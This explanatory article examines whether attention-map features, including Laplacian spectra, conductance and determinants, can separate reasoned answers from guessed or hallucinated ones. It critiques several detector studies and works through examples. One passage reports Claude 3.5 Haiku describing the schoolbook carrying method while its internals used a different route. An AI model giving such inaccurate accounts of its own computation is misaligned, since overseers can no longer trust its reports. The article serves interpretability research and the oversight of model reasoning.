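# Whether attention patterns in language models show reasoning or guessing

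## What an attention map shows and what the claim says

An attention map is a picture of the weights a language model uses to combine the parts of a text. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design that most current models use. For every token, a transformer computes weights over that token and the ones before it. Researchers with access to a model's internals can read these weights and draw them as a heatmap or graph. Several groups claim that the shape of the graph differs between sound and faulty answers, and some claim that the shape can be used to distinguish reasoning from guessing.

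Reasoning here means producing an answer through intermediate computations that the answer depends on. Guessing means producing an answer without those computations, whether or not the answer is right. A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the given text, however the model arrived at it.

### From tokens to an attention matrix

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which rewrites them. The vector that represents a token at a given layer is its hidden state. Every layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices and obtains three further vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another fix the weight between the two, and the value is the material that the weight multiplies.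 With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key vector. The product $QK^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every query with every key, one row per query. Dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large ones would leave the softmax with extremely small gradients and so hamper training; hence the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The softmax raises e to the power of each entry in a row and divides the results by their sum, so that every row adds up to 1. This table of weights, before the multiplication by V, is the head's attention matrix. GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads in its smallest version, which makes 144 such matrices for any one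 text.

A model that generates text from left to right must not use tokens it has yet to generate. The causal mask prevents this by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, those tokens get no weight, and the remaining weights in each row still add up to 1. All entries above the diagonal are therefore zero, and the first row contains a single 1 because the first token can attend only to itself.

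Take the text "Ice melts in spring" as four tokens, and a head with $d_k = 4$. Suppose that the query of "spring" has dot products of 3.58, 0, 1.38 and 0 with the four keys. Division by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives 1.79, 0, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials are, after rounding, 6, 1, 2 and 1. They sum to 10, so the weights are 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. With invented numbers for the other rows as well, the whole matrix might look like this, each row showing what one token draws on:

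| | Ice | melts | in | spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ice** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **melts** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| **in** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **spring** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In a graph of the matrix, each token is a node with an arrow to every token it attends to, including itself, and thicker arrows show larger weights. This gives six arrows between different tokens and four self-loops. The column for "Ice" adds up to 2.85 out of a total of 4. A token that receives a lot of attention regardless of the content is called an attention sink, and it is usually the first token in the text. A thick arrow doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the answer, because the effect also depends on the value vectors and on everything that later layers do.

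### Choices that shape the picture

The matrix is a fixed product of the model and the text. The picture also depends on the person who draws it.

If we drop the self-loops and keep only arrows with a weight of at least 0.3, three remain, all pointing to "Ice", and the graph is a star. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 adds two more, from "in" to "melts" and from "spring" to "in". If we ignore the direction of the arrows, the graph now contains two closed loops where it had none, although nothing in the model has changed. If we keep the direction, the only possible loops are self-loops, because under a causal mask every other arrow points backwards. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (2025) studies networks whose input is itself a graph. The cut-off can then be chosen so that the number of remaining edges roughly matches the number in the input, but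 ordinary text has no such number to match.

Averaging across heads matters as much. If a second head puts all its weight on the preceding token, averaging it with the first changes the row for "spring" to 0.3, 0.05, 0.6 and 0.05, and the thickest arrow now runs to "in" instead of "Ice". Real models contain similar heads. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) shows a GPT-2 head (layer 4, head 11, both counted from zero) that attends mostly to the previous token. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) draws the attention patterns of different heads and layers side by side for one sentence, and the patterns look quite different from each other.

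Published studies differ in what they examine. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looks for hallucinated answers to factual questions. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) also looks for hallucinations in such answers, as well as in summaries and encyclopedia-style passages. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) deals mainly with formal mathematical proofs. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo, 2026) tries to locate the first wrong step in a written solution.

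| Study | Heads | Direction of edges | Edges kept | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binkowski and colleagues | One graph per head and layer | Kept | All | Whether a second language model judged the answer wrong |
| Samaga and colleagues | Averaged within each layer | Ignored in counting loops | Only the largest weights | Whether people or a second language model found a hallucination |
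| Noël | Averaged within each layer | Removed | All | Whether the proof is logically valid |
| Kim and colleagues | Averaged within each layer | Kept | All but self-loops | Whether human experts found the step erroneous |

Noël removes direction by averaging the weight from token A to token B with the weight from B to A, so the 0.6 arrow from "spring" to "Ice" would become an undirected line of 0.3. He also tested three ways of merging heads on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. In telling valid from invalid proofs, the best accuracy was 94.1% when each head was weighted by its total attention, 93.6% with a plain average, and 91.4% with a single head. By his own formula, though, the first two methods are the same, because every row sums to 1 and so every head has the same total. The half-point difference between them must come from something other than the weighting.

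A detector then has to reduce the graph to a few numbers. The methods compared in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) use measures such as the share of attention that goes to the supplied context, determinants, and eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that encodes how the graph's nodes are connected.

### Reading failure off a picture

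A blog post, *X-raying a Transformer Forward Pass*, tries to diagnose an error from an attention map alone. Its author summed the weights over all heads and layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and plotted what the last token attended to in two prompts. After "The capital of France is Paris. Paris is a", the model predicted "city". After "The capital of Myanmar is", it predicted the beginning of "Yangon" with a confidence of 0.9999, although Myanmar moved its capital to Naypyidaw in 2006. The first token, which acts as the attention sink, received similar weights in the two cases (166 and 173). But the wrong prediction had 14 "active positions", 10 of them "unexpected", compared with 9 and 4 for the other prompt. The author concluded that attention had "routed to the wrong context".

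The count of active positions is no evidence for this. The post numbers positions from zero, and the last token is at position 8 in one prompt and 13 in the other, so the causal mask lets it attend to exactly 9 and 14 positions. The count of unexpected positions has the same defect. The author listed three expected positions for the first prompt and four for the second, which leaves 6 and 10 that could count as unexpected. One of those ten is "Myanmar", the only word in the prompt that identifies the country. Length is a confound here, a property that varies with the label and also changes the map, so the map seems to track the label.

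The author acknowledges that "Two traces is not a result" and plans to run 20 to 50 pairs of similar length. A version of *X-raying a Transformer Forward Pass* on Hugging Face omits that sentence and reports results from 80 prompt pairs on a 7-billion-parameter model. On average, the maps for right and wrong predictions differed most at layer 5.4 for capital cities, 12.8 for science facts and 13.4 for completing the names of entities. The author infers that compositional reasoning reaches an answer in deeper layers. But the three groups are kinds of question, and the design doesn't establish that the model reasoned about any of them.

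### Three strengths of the claim

The blog post infers a cause of the error from only a difference between two maps. Research papers sometimes make the same inference, and the claim has at least three versions that differ in strength.

The weakest version of the claim is that some feature of the attention map correlates with correctness. Binkowski and colleagues mostly stay with this version, writing that spectral features "coincide with hallucinations". A stronger version is that the map shows what kind of process produced the answer. Samaga and colleagues say they shift focus from what the model generates to how it reaches its conclusion, and Noël starts with the problem of verifying whether a model is "genuinely reasoning or pattern-matching". The strongest version is that the pattern is part of what makes the answer right, so disturbing the pattern would spoil the answer. Noël comes close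 to this when he writes that valid generation "necessitates a connected attention graph", and his abstract cites a causal ablation, which means removing a component to see what changes. But his limitations section describes the method as "Diagnostic, not causal".

These versions need different evidence. The first needs only answers of known correctness and a fair test on answers not used to tune the detector. The second needs some independent knowledge of how the model produced each answer. The third can be supported only by an intervention, in which the experimenter changes an internal part of the model, such as an attention weight, and measures the effect on the output.

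### Correct or incorrect, reasoned or guessed

Most published tests have labels for correctness only. Whether a model reasoned is a separate question, and the two can come apart in both directions. Suppose that someone buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 4:

| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoned** | Sound working: 3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 4 = 32 | Sound method with a slip: 3 × 12 = 34, and 34 − 4 = 30 |
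| **Guessed** | Lucky guess: "32", with no computation behind it | Unlucky guess: "40", with no computation behind it |

An experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gives fairly good evidence of answers in the top left cell. The experimenters stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its working on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and demanded an answer at once. Accuracy was 0.02 before any step, 0.27 after two, 0.77 after four and 0.99 with the full working. The answer depended on the steps. (The larger 7B model also improved with each step, but reached only 0.49.)

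*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) gives instructions for writing training examples that carry an error forward. Each example should have exactly one faulty step, and later steps should use the faulty value as if it were right. Such a text ends in a wrong answer but is consistent nearly all the way through. A detector that gives it a low score may be responding to the error, but it would be a mistake to call the answer a guess.

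Both lower cells occur in *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026). The experimenters withheld information that the model could have looked up, and they paired each visible prompt with two versions of that information, one that made the model's likely answer true and one that made it false. In 21 of the 64 cases where the model needed the missing evidence, it gave an unsupported answer, which was right by accident in 11 cases and wrong in 10. The same model produces the same attention maps when it reads and writes the same tokens, so no feature of a map could distinguish the answer that was right by accident from the wrong one in such a pair. A detector trained on correctness would have to treat the difference as noise.

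How often a correct answer comes with faulty reasoning depends heavily on the task. In *ProcessBench* (2024), human experts found erroneous steps in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers in the easiest of four problem sets, and in 51.8% in the hardest. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers from three small models, though that figure depends on the scoring cut-off. The question format also matters. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports that on true-or-false questions, about 96% of the faulty outputs from Google's Gemma model paired a correct choice with wrong reasoning.

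A faulty step still does not prove that the model guessed. In *GRACE* (2026), 49.5% of the solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the source text reached the correct answer. Some of those models had relied on memorised facts, but others identified and corrected the error, which is closer to reasoning than to guessing. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) offers a more direct check for solutions that jump to the right result without a logical connection. When the experimenters did not let the model write out any working, the right answer was among its top candidates for 83% of these problems, so it had access to the answer without the steps.

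A model's written working also doesn't settle what it computed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts a study by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model combined addition features with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60, but when asked, it described the carrying method taught in school. A label for reasoning therefore has to be based on the model's internals or on experiments on it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, offers one candidate. In questions that link two facts, it reports, genuine reasoning coincides with a hidden representation of the entity that connects them, and shortcuts bypass that representation.

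Forced scoring creates another gap between the label and the map. In this method, researchers feed a ready-made answer through the model and read its internals, instead of letting the model generate the answer. Noël works this way, passing the same texts through all seven models he studied. His initial collection held 154 valid proofs by people and 300 invalid ones by models. The resulting maps show how a model processes a written proof, which may or may not resemble how it would produce one. Kim and colleagues also feed in finished solutions, but they return each one to the model that wrote it, which comes much closer to the original computation.

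### Two measures of separation

Studies of attention maps mostly report their success as an AUROC or as Cohen's d. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, a detector might give three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two sound answers 0.5 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Binkowski and colleagues report values between 0.693 and 0.889 for their main method across three models and six sets of questions.

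Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. If a map feature takes the values 4, 5 and 6 for valid proofs and 2, 3 and 4 for invalid ones, the means are 5 and 3, both standard deviations are 1, and d is 2. By convention, a d of 0.8 counts as large. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under that assumption, the highest d that Noël reports for the full set of formal proofs, 3.30, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99, and the 0.78 he reports for informal mathematics corresponds to about 0.71.

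Both numbers depend on the label the detector is scored against. Suppose 50 answers came from reasoning and 50 from guessing, and 40 in each group were correct. A detector that perfectly separated correct answers from incorrect ones would have an AUROC of 1 for correctness but 0.5 for telling reasoned answers from guesses.

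## Measuring how connected a map is with the graph Laplacian

Several detectors that reduce an attention map to a few numbers take those numbers from spectral graph theory, which describes a graph using the eigenvalues of a matrix built from its edges. A number $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of a matrix $M$ if $Mv=\lambda v$ for some non-zero vector $v$, meaning that multiplying $v$ by $M$ only rescales it. The usual matrix is the graph Laplacian, whose eigenvalues measure, among other things, how close the graph is to splitting into disconnected pieces.

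### From the attention matrix to the Laplacian

In matrix form, the averaging by which Noël removes direction uses the transpose $A^{\top}$, which is the attention matrix $A$ with its rows and columns swapped:

$$W=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(A+A^{\top}\right)$$

The degree matrix $D$ has the row sums of $W$ on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so each token's entry is the total weight of the lines that meet at it. The Laplacian is the difference between the two:

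$$L=D-W$$

For the text "Ice melts in spring", with the invented weights of the earlier example, the degrees are 1.925, 0.8, 0.725 and 0.55, and the matrices are

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.375&0.25&0.3\\0.375&0.25&0.125&0.05\\0.25&0.125&0.25&0.1\\0.3&0.05&0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}0.925&-0.375&-0.25&-0.3\\-0.375&0.55&-0.125&-0.05\\-0.25&-0.125&0.475&-0.1\\-0.3&-0.05&-0.1&0.45\end{pmatrix}$$

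The weight a token gives to itself appears in both $D$ and $W$ and cancels, so this Laplacian depends only on attention between different tokens.

The Laplacian is useful because of what it does to a list of numbers $x$, one number per token:

$$x^{\top}Lx=\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,(x_i-x_j)^2$$

The sum is large when strongly linked tokens have very different numbers. It can't be negative, and it is zero when all tokens have the same number, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.53, 0.62 and 1.25.

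The second-smallest eigenvalue, here 0.53, is called the Fiedler value. It is the lowest value the sum can take when the numbers add up to zero and their squares add up to 1. If a graph consists of two pieces with no link between them, all tokens in each piece can have the same number, with the two numbers chosen to meet both conditions. The sum is then zero, and so is the Fiedler value. A weak link between the pieces raises the Fiedler value slightly above zero. Noël interprets a higher Fiedler value as stronger global connectivity and more efficient information flow.

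### Two opposite maps with the same Fiedler value

That reading runs into trouble with two very simple attention patterns. In one of them, every token attends equally to itself and to all earlier tokens. Token $i$ then gives a weight of $1/i$ to each, and the undirected link between token $i$ and any earlier token is $1/(2i)$. Suppose there are $n$ tokens, and assign the number 1 to all of them except the last, which gets $-(n-1)$. An earlier token differs in number only from the last one. The difference is $n$ and the link is $1/(2n)$, so multiplication by $L$ turns its 1 into $1/2$. For the last token, the $n-1$ links together give $-(n-1)/2$. Multiplication by $L$ has halved every number, which makes $1/2$ an eigenvalue. The other non-zero eigenvalues are

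$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{k+1}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n}\right),\qquad k=2,\dots,n-1$$

and all of these are larger. The Fiedler value is therefore $1/2$ at any length from two tokens up.

In the opposite pattern, every token attends only to the first token. The graph is a star whose links all have weight $1/2$. If we assign 1 to the second token, −1 to the third and 0 to the rest, the contributions to the first token cancel, and $L$ again halves every number. The eigenvalues are 0, $1/2$ repeated $n-2$ times, and $n/2$, so with three or more tokens the Fiedler value is again $1/2$.

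So a head that spreads its attention as evenly as possible has the same Fiedler value, 0.5, as a head that attends only to the first token, and this value alone can't distinguish them. The full list of eigenvalues can. At 100 tokens, the largest eigenvalue is about 2.3 for even attention and 50 for first-token attention. Noël also examines a normalised Laplacian, $I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$, which corrects for differences in degree and also distinguishes the two heads. With three tokens, its second-smallest eigenvalue is 0.56 for even attention and 1 for first-token attention.

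A low Fiedler value is hard to interpret too. A head that attends only to the preceding token produces a chain, whose Fiedler value is $1-\cos(\pi/n)$, or about 0.0005 at 100 tokens. Heads close to this pattern occur in ordinary working models, as the GPT-2 example showed, and they aren't evidence of a faulty answer.

### Three measures that also use the hidden states

Noël computes three more measures from the same Laplacian and the model's hidden states. Let $X$ be the matrix with one hidden state per row, and let $u_1,\dots,u_N$ be the eigenvectors of $L$, ordered by eigenvalue. Any set of values on the tokens can be written as a weighted sum of these eigenvectors. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change little between strongly linked tokens, and Noël calls them low-frequency by analogy with sound. The energy of the hidden states in eigenvector $u_m$ is $e_m=\lVert u_m^{\top}X\rVert^2$,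 and its share of the total is $p_m=e_m/\sum_r e_r$.

The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) is the share of the energy above a cut-off $K$, by default the middle of the list:

$$\mathrm{HFER}=\sum_{m=K+1}^{N}p_m$$

Spectral entropy measures how widely the energy is spread over the patterns. It is 0 when a single pattern holds all of it and $\log N$ when all patterns hold equal shares:

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_{m=1}^{N}p_m\log p_m$$

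Smoothness compares the variation of the hidden states across the graph with the most that vectors of their overall size could show, where $\lambda_N$ is the largest eigenvalue:

$$\mathrm{Smoothness}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(X^{\top}LX)}{\lambda_N\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

A smoothness of 1 means that linked tokens have identical hidden states.

The table shows how much depends on $X$. It compares four choices of hidden states on the same map of four tokens with even attention. Each hidden state is a single number, and the entropy uses natural logarithms.

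| Hidden states of the four tokens | HFER | Spectral entropy | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 0.32 |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

HFER and smoothness go from one end of their range to the other even though the attention stays the same. A difference in either measure between valid and invalid proofs may therefore come from the attention, the hidden states or the way they fit together. By Noël's own formulas, only the Fiedler value depends on attention alone, although he describes his approach as one that operates on attention structure "rather than hidden states". His classifier for proofs typically uses HFER or smoothness.

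HFER and spectral entropy also have a technical problem with maps that resemble a star. All but two of a star's eigenvalues are equal, so the corresponding eigenvectors are not unique, and any rotation of them is equally valid. With four or more tokens, the default cut-off for HFER falls inside this group of equal eigenvalues. HFER and spectral entropy then depend on which eigenvectors the software returns, but smoothness does not.

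### LLM-Check and LapEigvals

Two hallucination detectors also take numbers from attention matrices, but neither computes a Fiedler value. The earlier one is *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024). *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) sorts LLM-Check's features into three families, based on the hidden states, the attention and the output probabilities. The hidden-state family uses the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which records how the components of the hidden states vary together.

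The attention score is the logarithm of the determinant of each head's attention matrix, summed over the heads. A causal attention matrix has only zeros above its diagonal, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. For "Ice melts in spring", that product is 1 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.00625, and its natural logarithm is −5.08. The score therefore depends only on the diagonal entries, which measure how much each token attends to itself and which cancel in Noël's Laplacian.

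This attention score needs no training and very little computation. Sriramanan and colleagues report speedups of up to 45 and 450 times over other methods and significantly better detection on diverse datasets, including cases where the model had reference documents. But when Binkowski and colleagues tested the score on answers to factual questions, its AUROC was only 0.493 to 0.594, where 0.5 is chance. They note, as Sriramanan and colleagues had, that the score's performance can depend heavily on which layer it is taken from, and this may explain some of the difference.

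Binkowski and colleagues developed LapEigvals as an improvement. They suspected that hallucinations involve some kind of bottleneck in the flow of information, and they chose the Laplacian because it can reveal bottlenecks in a graph. Their Laplacian differs from Noël's in two respects. It keeps the direction of the edges, and it defines the degree $d_{ii}$ of a token as the average attention the token receives from itself and all later tokens:

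$$L=D-A,\qquad d_{ii}=\frac{\text{total of column } i \text{ of } A}{\text{number of non-zero entries in column } i}$$

This matrix has only zeros above the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, $d_{ii}-a_{ii}$. Each one is the average attention a token receives minus the attention it pays to itself. In the example, "Ice" receives 2.85 from four tokens, an average of 0.7125, and pays 1 to itself, so its eigenvalue is −0.2875. The other three are −0.05, −0.025 and 0. The last token's eigenvalue is always 0 because no later token can attend to it.

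The bottleneck hypothesis requires these features to detect bottlenecks, but they can't. If "in" shifts 0.05 of its attention from "Ice" to "melts", and "spring" shifts 0.05 from "melts" to "Ice", both tokens' attention changes, but every column total and diagonal entry stays the same, and so do all the eigenvalues. LapEigvals measures how much attention each token receives relative to its self-attention. It doesn't record which tokens that attention comes from, which is the information needed to identify a bottleneck.

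For each head in each layer, Binkowski and colleagues keep the $k$ largest eigenvalues, where $k$ is between 5 and 100. They join these into one vector per answer, compress it to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, and train a logistic regression to separate hallucinated from sound answers. The questions come from six collections, ranging in size from TruthfulQA with 817 questions to HaluEval with 10,000, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5 (a small model from Microsoft) each answered all six sets, giving 18 comparisons. In the table, AttnLogDet and AttnEigvals are variants that Binkowski and colleagues built for comparison, and the means are averages of their published figures.

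| Method | What it takes from each head | Trained on labels | Lowest and highest AUROC | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Check's attention score | Log-determinant, summed over heads | No | 0.493 to 0.594 | 0.54 |
| AttnLogDet | Log-determinant, one value per head | Yes | 0.690 to 0.848 | 0.78 |
| AttnEigvals | Largest self-attention weights | Yes | 0.694 to 0.850 | 0.79 |
| LapEigvals | Largest differences between attention received and self-attention | Yes | 0.693 to 0.889 | 0.82 |

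LapEigvals came first in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The biggest gain in the table, from 0.54 to 0.78, is between two methods that use the same log-determinants and no Laplacian. The better one, AttnLogDet, keeps the log-determinants separate and learns from labelled answers which heads matter and in which direction. On average, the Laplacian adds only about 0.03 to the score of a classifier trained on self-attention weights alone, though Binkowski and colleagues call it "the crucial step".

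They have some evidence that the extra information is real. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, LapEigvals did better with 5 eigenvalues per head than AttnEigvals did with 100. Using all layers together also beat the best single layer in every model, so the differences between hallucinated and sound answers are spread through the network. They found statistically significant differences between the two in 91% of the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, but with thousands of answers even a tiny difference can be significant.

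The method has practical limits. A classifier trained on one set of questions does worse on another, and all the methods in the comparison transferred badly to TruthfulQA. A classifier also doesn't carry over to a model with a different number of layers or heads. The text must contain at least $k$ tokens, which suggests that length affects these scores.

### Conductance

Dahlem and colleagues use a different measure of connectivity, conductance, which describes bottlenecks directly. They list every token twice, once as a query that gives attention and once as a key that receives it. Each attention weight then becomes a link between a query and a key. For any set $S$ of these nodes,

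$$\phi(S)=\frac{\text{weight of the links between } S \text{ and the rest}}{\min(\mathrm{vol}(S),\,\mathrm{vol}(\bar S))}$$

where the volume of a set is the total weight of the links at its nodes, and $\bar S$ contains all nodes outside $S$. The conductance of the graph is the lowest $\phi(S)$ that any division achieves. It lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that some division severs very little of the attention.

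Suppose we cut "Ice melts in spring" in the middle, with "Ice" and "melts" on one side in both their roles. The later two words send 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.45 of their attention across the cut. The volumes of the two sides are 5.45 and 2.55, so $\phi(S)$ is 1.45/2.55, or about 0.57.

The number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the length of the text, and no known method finds the best one efficiently in general. Dahlem and colleagues therefore estimate conductance. They divide each column of $A$ by the square root of its total, which gives a matrix $\mathcal{M}$, and compute its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along certain perpendicular directions. The largest is always 1. The second largest, $\sigma_2$, confines the true conductance through a classical result, the Cheeger inequality:

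$$\frac{\phi^2}{2}\le 1-\sigma_2\le 2\phi$$

They then sort the nodes by the singular vector for $\sigma_2$, try every cut-off along this order and keep the lowest $\phi(S)$. The result is not guaranteed to be close to the true value, but on randomised comparison maps it was within a factor of two.

If each token attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, a cut between the first $t$ tokens and the rest has weight $tu$, and the earlier side has volume $t(2+u)$, where $u=\frac{1}{t+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}$. Hence $\phi$ is at least $u/(2+u)$. Dahlem and colleagues derive from this that $\phi$ never falls below 1/5 for such cuts, however long the text, and that its minimum approaches 0.36 in long texts. If each token attends only to the most recent $w$ tokens, including itself, at most $w$ units of attention can cross any such cut. For a cut in the middle of the text, $\phi$ is then at most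 $2w/n$, which shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

At 100 tokens, the patterns from the earlier example compare as follows.

| Attention pattern | Fiedler value | $\phi$ for a cut in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Equal attention to all tokens so far | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| All attention on the first token | 0.5 | 1 |
| All attention on the preceding token | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

Conductance separates the two patterns with the same Fiedler value, but in a surprising order. Dahlem and colleagues interpret low conductance as a sign that attention is too concentrated and high conductance as a sign that it is too diffuse. Yet the most concentrated pattern possible, in which all attention goes to one token, has the highest conductance in the table. This pattern is a star, for which $\sigma_2$ is 0, so by the Cheeger inequality its conductance is at least 0.5 wherever the graph is cut. Conductance is low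 when tokens attend mostly to nearby tokens, as in the last row. A researcher who finds low conductance can conclude that some parts of the text are poorly linked, but not that the model relied on only a few tokens overall.

### The orientation-blindness theorem

Conductance indicates how much attention connects two parts of a text. By the main theorem of *Self-Attention as Transport*, such measures can't show in which direction the information flows if they are computed from the singular values of $\mathcal{M}$, or from the eigenvalues of its symmetric part $\frac{1}{2}(\mathcal{M}+\mathcal{M}^{\top})$. Any measure computed this way has the same value for $\mathcal{M}$ and for its transpose, which reverses every arrow in the graph. Dahlem and colleagues call these measures orientation-blind.

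The proof for the symmetric part takes one line, because swapping $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{M}^{\top}$ in the sum changes nothing. For the singular values, Dahlem and colleagues place the matrix and its transpose in a larger one:

$$\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{M})=\begin{pmatrix}0&\mathcal{M}\\\mathcal{M}^{\top}&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{M})$ are the singular values of $\mathcal{M}$ and their negatives. Listing the keys before the queries turns $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{M})$ into $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{M}^{\top})$. Reordering the nodes doesn't change the eigenvalues, so $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{M}^{\top}$ have the same singular values.

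For example, in a model without a causal mask, the first of three tokens can attend only to the second, the second only to the third, and the third only to the first. Reversing all the arrows gives a cycle that runs the other way. Both maps have three singular values of 1, and the symmetric part of each links every pair of tokens with a weight of $1/2$.

The theorem is precise about what gets lost. These measures are blind to the direction of the asymmetry but can still respond to its amount. Dahlem and colleagues measure the amount with a coefficient $G$, the size of the antisymmetric part $\mathcal{M}_{\mathrm{asym}}=\frac{1}{2}(\mathcal{M}-\mathcal{M}^{\top})$ divided by the size of $\mathcal{M}$. $G$ is itself orientation-blind, as a matrix and its transpose have the same $G$. They also prove a limit for measures outside the blind class. If a measure $F$ never changes by more than $L_F$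 times the size of a change in the matrix, then

$$|F(\mathcal{M})-F(\mathcal{M}^{\top})|\le 2L_F\,\lVert\mathcal{M}_{\mathrm{asym}}\rVert_F$$

because $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{M}^{\top}$ differ by exactly $2\mathcal{M}_{\mathrm{asym}}$. A nearly symmetric map has little direction for any such measure to find.

They also show that all transpose-invariant measures together miss only direction, though any single measure may miss much more. For example, the even-attention map and the star map aren't transposes of each other, but they have the same Fiedler value.

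The theorem matters less than its name suggests for the language models that the detectors above examine, because the causal mask fixes the direction of every arrow in advance. A map and its reversal can both satisfy the mask only if each token attends only to itself. Anyone who knows that the map is causal can recover $A$ exactly from Noël's $W$ by doubling the entries below the diagonal, keeping the diagonal as it is, and deleting the entries above it. Noël loses information only when he reduces $W$ to a few numbers. In models without a causal mask, such as BERT, Google's 2018 text encoder, a map and its reversal can both occur, so $W$ leaves the direction ambiguous.

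The theorem also appears to cover less than Dahlem and colleagues claim. They list LapEigvals among the orientation-blind methods and describe its Laplacian as that of a symmetrised graph. But the definition in Binkowski and colleagues doesn't symmetrise the graph, and reversing the attention changes the eigenvalues. Reversing all the arrows in "Ice melts in spring" changes the eigenvalue for "melts" from −0.05 to 0.25, because the column totals of the reversed matrix are the row totals of the original. Transposing the finished Laplacian would leave its eigenvalues unchanged, as with any matrix, but the result isn't the Laplacian of the reversed map, because $D$ would still contain the attention each token received in the original direction.

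The theorem doesn't apply to methods based on hidden states, including the one in LLM-Check, because they don't analyse the attention matrix. It also doesn't imply that direction would help to detect hallucinations, let alone guessing. Dahlem and colleagues acknowledge that a component that a measure can't detect may carry no usable signal, and in most of their tests $G$ only weakly distinguished factual from hallucinated answers.

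## The claim that valid proofs have a recognisable attention spectrum

*A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) reports that recent work applying graph spectra to language models has concentrated on detecting hallucinations and verifying reasoning. Noël attempts to verify reasoning in *Geometry of Reason*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. He claims that valid mathematical proofs leave a characteristic spectral signature in a model's attention, whichever company built the model. He had already applied similar measures to hallucinations in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) and to contaminated context in *Catching Contamination Before Generation* (2025).

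Noël states the claim more strongly in some venues than in others. In a summary for lay readers, Noël writes that the answer to whether a model has genuinely reasoned is "hidden in the model's own internal wiring". For another conference, ICLR, Noël listed the work under a different subtitle and offered only "soft assurances" of reasoning integrity.

### The experiment

The hypothesis comes from graph signal processing, the study of numbers attached to the nodes of a graph. If a model integrates the parts of a valid argument coherently, tokens that attend strongly to each other should have similar hidden states. HFER, the share of energy in high-frequency patterns, should then be low and smoothness high. An invalid argument should produce rougher hidden states and a less connected graph.

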